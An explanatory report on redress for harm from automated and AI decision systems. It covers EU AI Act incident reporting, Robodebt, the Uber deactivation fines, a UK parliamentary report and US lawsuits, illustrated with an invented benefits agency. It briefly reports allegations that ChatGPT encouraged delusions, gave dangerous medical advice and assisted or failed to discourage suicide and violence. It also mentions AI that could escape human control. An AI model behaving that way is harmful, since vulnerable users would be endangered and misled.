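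An organisation should withdraw an AI system when repeated corrections fail the same test, when nobody can work out why the system makes errors, or when a simpler process does the job with less harm. It must withdraw the system if it has no legal power to do what the system does, even if the software could be made more accurate.

### Testing the correction and telling people

A correction can create a new fault. Suppose the provider changes the rule so that two wages four weeks apart count as one job paid every four weeks. A claimant with two jobs, each paying 900 euros a month, earns more than the invented agency's limit of 1,400 euros, but the new rule might treat her second wage as a duplicate. The test should therefore include people with two jobs, along with the upheld complaints, the 54 errors from the sample and many correct flags.

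Once the correction has passed, the agency enters the result in its risk register and replaces its estimate of wrongly stopped payments with the number it found. It should also write to the people who complained. The claimant who telephoned on 8 April and the adviser who noticed the pattern should both hear that the agency has changed the wage rule, how many others it found and what they will receive. If the agency decides to leave something as it is, it should tell them why, because people who get no answer are unlikely to report the next fault.

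### When a complaint becomes a reportable incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
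- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

A benefits system is most likely to fall under the last of these. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

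| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" harming people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report to meet the deadline. It then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the system. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures.

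Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). If the provider does not answer within a further 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The guidance is not final, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Act was amended in July 2026.

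The European Commission would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. It is reasonable to spare authorities a flood of minor reports, but an organisation may not know it has a large-scale problem unless it looks for one. The invented agency would see only 50 small mistakes if it handled its 50 upheld complaints one by one, whereas checking a sample would reveal roughly 1,000 wrongly stopped payments, with a disproportionate share probably falling on one minority. It would then have a strong reason to tell the provider. Because the reporting deadline runs from the day someone becomes aware of the problem, an organisation that prefers not to report has an incentive not to check. An auditor should therefore ask when the organisation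 last checked for large-scale problems.

It is not entirely clear when the duty to report incidents under Article 73 starts. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 73 is not in any of them, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that make a system high-risk and the deployer's duty in Article 26. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the final vote, counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. The duty to report therefore probably starts in practice with the other high-risk duties, which for a benefits system means December 2027. The invented agency would do well to agree a reporting procedure with its provider before then.

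### What incident databases can reveal

Article 73 does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, so outsiders who want to know what has gone wrong elsewhere rely on voluntary collections. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles and groups them by event. It distinguishes an incident, where AI has led to harm, from a hazard, where it could have. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from the public, which its editors check before adding. It also depends heavily on press reports.

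The monitor's entry on the Uber fine is typical. An AI system wrote the summary, chose labels such as "workers" and "economic/property", and explained why the event counted as an incident and not a hazard. The OECD warns readers not to report the information as its official view. An assessor can use such an entry to find the news reports and the regulator's decision, but she should read those before relying on it.

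These collections are most useful before an organisation buys or launches a system. The invented agency could search them for benefit fraud tools, find out how those tools had failed elsewhere and add the failures to its assessment. It could also ask a supplier about any case involving the supplier's product.

The agency can't learn from either collection how often such tools fail, because neither records how many systems are running without trouble, and journalists never hear of most mistakes. A claimant who goes without her income for nine days will not appear in either. A rise in the number of entries could mean more harm, more AI in use or more reporters interested in it. A supplier with no entries may have a safe product or just a little-known one.

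### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process that became known as Robodebt to claim back supposed overpayments of benefits. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, the department took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period to produce an assumed income for each fortnight. It then compared this with what the person had reported.

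The flaw is in the averaging. Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of a tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights of the year, at 500 dollars a fortnight, so she seems to have concealed 6,500 dollars. The calculation is simple arithmetic and needs no machine learning. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages, but many people claim benefits because their wages are not steady.

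The department left people to explain the difference themselves. If they did not supply enough information, it decided they owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from later benefits, seize their tax refunds or take money from their bank accounts. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the eventual court case, was twice pursued for a debt of more than 14,000 dollars, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

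The government had reason to doubt the method before introducing it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, advised that benefits legally depended on a person's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to the cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not. The proposal left out the legal risk, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The government expected the wider package to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through this measure.

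People who challenged their debts often had a good case. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many rulings. In Beach's view, the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, yet the scheme continued for another two and a half years. A tribunal ruling settles only the debt of the person who appealed, so unless someone in the department is required to ask which other debts rest on the same method, the department can keep sending out demands however many cases it loses.

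By the end, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Prygodicz and others began a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that included about 112 million dollars in addition to refunds. The judge, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. In his view, a blunder is usually a likelier explanation than a plot (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’*, 2021).

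A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It uncovered many thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled before the appeal hearing, so no court has decided whether those officials broke the law. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

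The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation, up to 60 million for administration and 13.5 million for legal costs. Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and wrote that no sum could be adequate for the suffering it had caused. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

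### How quickly compensation arrives

Robodebt claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People from whom the government collected money they did not owe can receive a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without further evidence. Others, such as those who never repaid anything, can receive 1,000 dollars if they show that the false debt caused them loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to 50,000 dollars for psychiatric illness, but it requires evidence and takes longer. Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual ones to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

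People also had to register to get compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, although the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 who received unlawful demands. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government. The people least able to deal with official letters are therefore likely to lose out again, as they do when an agency waits for complaints.

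The Dutch government tried to move faster after the childcare benefits scandal. In December 2020 it promised 30,000 euros to each wronged parent, before anyone had worked out individual losses. Many parents received the money the following year, but tens of thousands applied and officials had to check who qualified. Parents with larger losses needed a separate assessment, and many waited years for it. Australia's individual assessments look likely to be as slow.

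The invented agency could learn from both countries. Its records show whose payments it stopped and for how long, so it can repay the 950 households without an application. It could add 50 euros for each week a household went without income, which would cost 285,000 euros if each went without for six weeks. Assessing every household's losses individually would take 1,900 hours, at two hours each. People who suffered more, for example by losing their home, could accept the flat sum at once and still ask for an individual assessment.

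## Taking a complaint to a regulator or a court

The benefits agency in the invented example corrected its mistake within days. If it had instead rejected the claimant's complaint and insisted that her income was too high, she would have kept losing 300 euros a week until someone outside the agency overruled it. Most rules on AI would have done little for her at that point. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that these rules concentrate on preventing harm and need effective remedies for the harm that still occurs.

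### Where a person can go

In the EU, a person affected by an AI system could take a complaint to five kinds of body. Their powers differ so much that choosing the wrong one could delay the complaint by months.

| Body | Who may complain | What it must do | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their personal data, or a non-profit group acting for them | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome | Correction or disclosure of data, an end to the processing, a fine |
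| Market surveillance authority | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act | Take the complaint into account | Changes to a system, its withdrawal, a fine |
| Equality body | Anyone who thinks they have suffered discrimination | Say whether it will pursue the case | In some countries a binding decision, in others only an opinion |
| Ombudsman | Usually anyone a public body has treated badly, once they have complained to that body | Decide whether to investigate | Normally nothing, because it can only recommend |
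| Court or tribunal | Anyone with a legal claim of their own | Decide the case | A new decision, back payments, compensation |

The claimant should first appeal to the court or tribunal that hears benefits cases, since it can order the agency to pay her. Complaining to a regulator usually doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal, so if she waits for the regulator's answer, she may lose her chance to get the money.

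### What each body owes the person who complains

A data protection authority could examine whether the invented agency used inaccurate data about the claimant's income, or whether its reviewer did so little that the software in effect made the decision. If the claimant hears nothing from the authority for three months, she can take it to court. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that courts must be able to fully review an authority's decision on a complaint.

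But she can't insist on a penalty. In a German case, a savings bank disciplined an employee who had looked at a customer's data without permission, and the authority took no action against the bank. The Court of Justice held in September 2024 that an authority may decline to act if the organisation has already dealt with the breach. Fines are also rare. The Dutch authority imposed them in 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Member states also decide whether authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries an authority could order the invented agency to change its practice but not fine it.

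Market surveillance authorities check whether products comply with EU law, and the AI Act extends their work to AI systems. Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain to these authorities, even if the system has not affected them. An advice centre could therefore report the invented agency's wage rule without naming a client.

Article 85 requires the authority to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to a decision. It also provides no route to court if the authority does nothing, although national law may.

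Legislators postponed other provisions of the Act but not Article 85, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It is of little use against a benefits system for now, because the Act's high-risk duties have not started. A worker whose employer uses software to infer her emotions has a better case, because the Act has banned most such uses at work since February 2025. The European Commission enforces the Act for some AI systems. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked the Commission to better protect outsiders who give it information.

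Equality bodies are useful when the evidence of discrimination is in aggregate figures that individuals can't see. A minority claimant at the invented agency would know that she had been flagged, but not that the system wrongly flags her group more than twice as often as everyone else. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a high-risk system's documentation. If that isn't enough to determine whether rights were breached, they can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system.

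An ombudsman costs the claimant nothing and can look at unfair treatment that broke no law, but the public body can ignore the ombudsman's recommendations. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost childcare benefit and recommended that the government compensate them. The families waited more than two years for the first payments.

People can claim compensation in court for financial loss and distress under Article 82 of the GDPR, but the Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that they must prove harm as well as a breach. At the invented agency, the reviewer confirmed a flag without opening the file of the claimant who had hidden a second job. That claimant might prove that the decision was unlawfully automated and still receive nothing. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold from 9 December 2026, would not help either claimant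 because they cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a stopped benefit.

### The French drivers' complaint against Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned what Uber told drivers about their data, transfers of that data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers from the platform.

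The drivers had help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain the data apps hold on them. Its research indicated that Uber's deactivation process was automated and gave drivers no warning or chance to appeal. The association's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), names the driver Brahim Ben Ali as the movement's leader and dates the complaint to 2019, a year earlier than CNIL does.

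Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and reached three decisions.

| Decision | What it concerned | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Information for drivers and access to their data | 10 million euros |
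| July 2024 | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States | 290 million euros |
| August 2026 | Automated deactivation and poor information about it | 824.99 million euros |

The third decision covers the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. The AP concluded that no person took part in these decisions. It found that Uber had breached the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects and the duty to inform people about such decisions. Uber has since ended both breaches, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

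The law caps such a fine at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that the cap for Uber was about 1.78 billion euros, so the AP imposed a little under half that amount.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

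That figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. Losing a week's income may be serious for a driver who is paying off a car. To settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivation, the courts will have to examine what Uber's staff did, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did in 2023 when they found human reviews of dismissals to be merely symbolic.

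### What the drivers have received

None of the fine goes to the drivers, although it amounts to about 4.8 million euros for each of the 171 who complained. CNIL informed them of the outcome, as the GDPR requires. To get compensation, they have to bring or join another case.

Even the first decision may not have given the drivers their data, which they needed to argue in French employment tribunals that they were really employees. According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), they would get access only after the authorities had dealt with Uber's appeal. That appeal and the challenge to the second fine were both still open in August 2026.

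Several groups now want to use the findings to seek compensation. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action. A British group, Drivers Representation & Advocacy, is planning its own collective challenge with PersonalData.IO's help, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns*. Fines have so far mattered more than damages in Dutch data protection cases, but the law firm CMS thinks the first large class actions could change this.

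In one such action, Worker Info Exchange International asked the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026 to rule on how Uber sets pay and allocates work in seven European countries. It claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). Uber categorically rejects the allegations (MLex, 2026, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*). The action is separate from the French complaint, and a win would not compensate drivers for deactivated accounts.

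Courts can order reinstatement and compensation, which can help individual drivers more than a fine. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. However, Uber did not attend the hearing, so the court ruled by default (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021), and the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

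### What six years show about collective complaints

The complaint succeeded, whereas 171 separate ones might have failed because Uber could have treated each as an isolated mistake. By pooling their data, the drivers could show a pattern. They also needed only one organisation to deal with two national authorities, and they could complain in French about a company based in Amsterdam.

But the complaint did not protect drivers quickly. The practices continued until 2022, about two years after LDH complained, and nothing public shows whether the complaint caused Uber to end them. The AP also dealt with the loss of income last, though it was probably the drivers' most urgent problem. A group with a similar complaint should ask the authority to start with the decisions that are still costing people money. Meanwhile, its members should keep their messages, ratings and payment records for a later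 claim, and get advice on the deadline for it.

Future cases may move faster. Under an EU regulation that applies from April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision in a cross-border case, or 27 in a complex one. The AP needed 64 months from the start of its investigation to its third decision. The new limits will not shorten appeals, which can overturn a fine altogether. According to an analysis from May 2026 cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines.

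### What a British parliamentary committee found missing

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, spent more than a year examining whether British law protects people from harm by AI. It took evidence from regulators, technology companies, campaigners and the minister for AI. Its report, published on 14 September 2026, concluded that the law does not protect people well enough.

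The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know that an AI system has affected them and lack effective ways to challenge the result. The law is scattered across sectors and types of harm, and no single body coordinates the regulators. Some people therefore suffer harm that no regulator covers. The committee's examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

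It also criticised the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risk. This could happen to the invented agency. The provider's wage rule is part of the reason the agency owes money to the 950 households that never complained, but if the contract excluded the provider's liability, the agency would have to pay the full amount. Moving all the liability to the provider would be no fairer, because the agency chose to let reviewers decide without payslips.

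*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the committee's call for an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Developers and deployers would each have to take steps to prevent harm, according to their role. The riskiest permitted systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Organisations would have to say when they use AI that significantly affects people, and explain what they use it for. A new independent regulator would be the central contact for concerns and could impose sanctions. The committee also says that having a human in the loop of an automated decision does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

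Some of the committee's proposals go far beyond remedies. It would ban both software that infers emotions and the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Putting such a ban in the same bill as a right to an explanation could delay the simpler measure, because the ban is likely to be much more controversial.

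In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness told MPs and peers to expect a narrow bill, and said the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would probably not help someone whose benefits depend on a faulty wage rule.

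The government had two months to answer the committee. That deadline has passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group and others have written to the prime minister. A second parliamentary committee has since raised part of the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in British rules on AI safety.

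### Attorneys general and private suits in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI and no equivalent of Europe's data protection authorities. State attorneys general do much of the enforcement, and they can sue companies under laws against deceiving or mistreating consumers. Anyone can complain to an attorney general, but the attorney general chooses which cases to bring and represents the state, not the person who complained. A successful suit can lead to a court order, penalties and sometimes money for consumers.

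Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints include allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

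These suits target the company that built the system, where the British committee thinks more of the responsibility belongs. They are at a much earlier stage than the Uber case, and nobody has yet proved the allegations against OpenAI. The AP could investigate, reach a finding and impose a fine before any court was involved, whereas an attorney general has to persuade a court first.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. A private suit can win compensation for the injured person, and the court can make the company hand over internal documents. Lawyers often take such cases for a share of the award, so a person without savings can sue if it is likely to be large. Someone who has lost 1,800 euros would struggle to find a lawyer on those terms unless many others joined the case.

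An affected person can also sue the provider, even if they dealt only with the deployer. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. He said that employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating, and these rulings did not decide whether it had.

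The right to sue matters more when a regulator stops pursuing a type of complaint. In September 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close complaints about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Hiring software often leads to such complaints. Applicants could still go to court, but they would have to gather evidence without the commission's help.

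Colorado's experience shows how uncertain new rights can be. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which required developers and deployers to take care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had applied. The new law is narrower, starts on 1 January 2027 and deals mainly with notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected job applicant can report an employer but has to rely on older discrimination law to sue.

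### One AI regulator or many

If the invented agency rejected the claimant's complaint, she might have to go to a tribunal for the money, a data protection authority for the inaccurate income figure, an equality body for the effect on her minority and a market surveillance authority for the system itself. Each would examine only part of the problem. A single AI regulator could investigate all of it, and the claimant would have to complain to only one body. It could also develop technical skills that a small equality body could not afford.

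Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's communications, data protection and equality regulators cannot currently approve or refuse an AI product in advance.

The comparison works better for some systems than for others, because a medicine has much the same effect in every hospital, while the harm from an AI tool often depends on how the deployer uses it. A regulator could approve the invented agency's flagging system assuming that reviewers read payslips, and the agency could then leave the payslips out. Judging a benefits decision also requires knowing benefits law, just as judging a diagnostic tool requires knowing medicine, so a single AI regulator would have to hire experts in every field or keep asking the sector regulators for advice.

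A new AI regulator might not solve the most immediate problem. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators told the committee they lacked resources more than legal powers. If a government set up the new body with money and specialists taken from existing regulators, complaints about AI could take longer to answer. Handling AI complaints separately would also cause arguments over which cases involve AI. Robodebt's victims, for example, needed a remedy whether or not the scheme counted as AI.

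A central body with limited tasks, alongside the sector regulators, would probably work better. It would examine providers and their models, lend technical staff to other regulators and look for faults that appear in several sectors. The sector regulators would still decide individual cases. A person could complain to any of them, and whichever received the complaint would have to pass it on, as CNIL did for the French drivers.

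Regulators would need legal permission to share what they learn. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission for a law allowing this in July 2026, PPC Land reports, and warned that complaints were increasing, partly because of AI, and straining the authorities' resources. Someone should also remain responsible for each complaint until the claimant has an answer. Otherwise, a regulator could tell a claimant that it had forwarded her complaint, and she might never find out which regulator had it.
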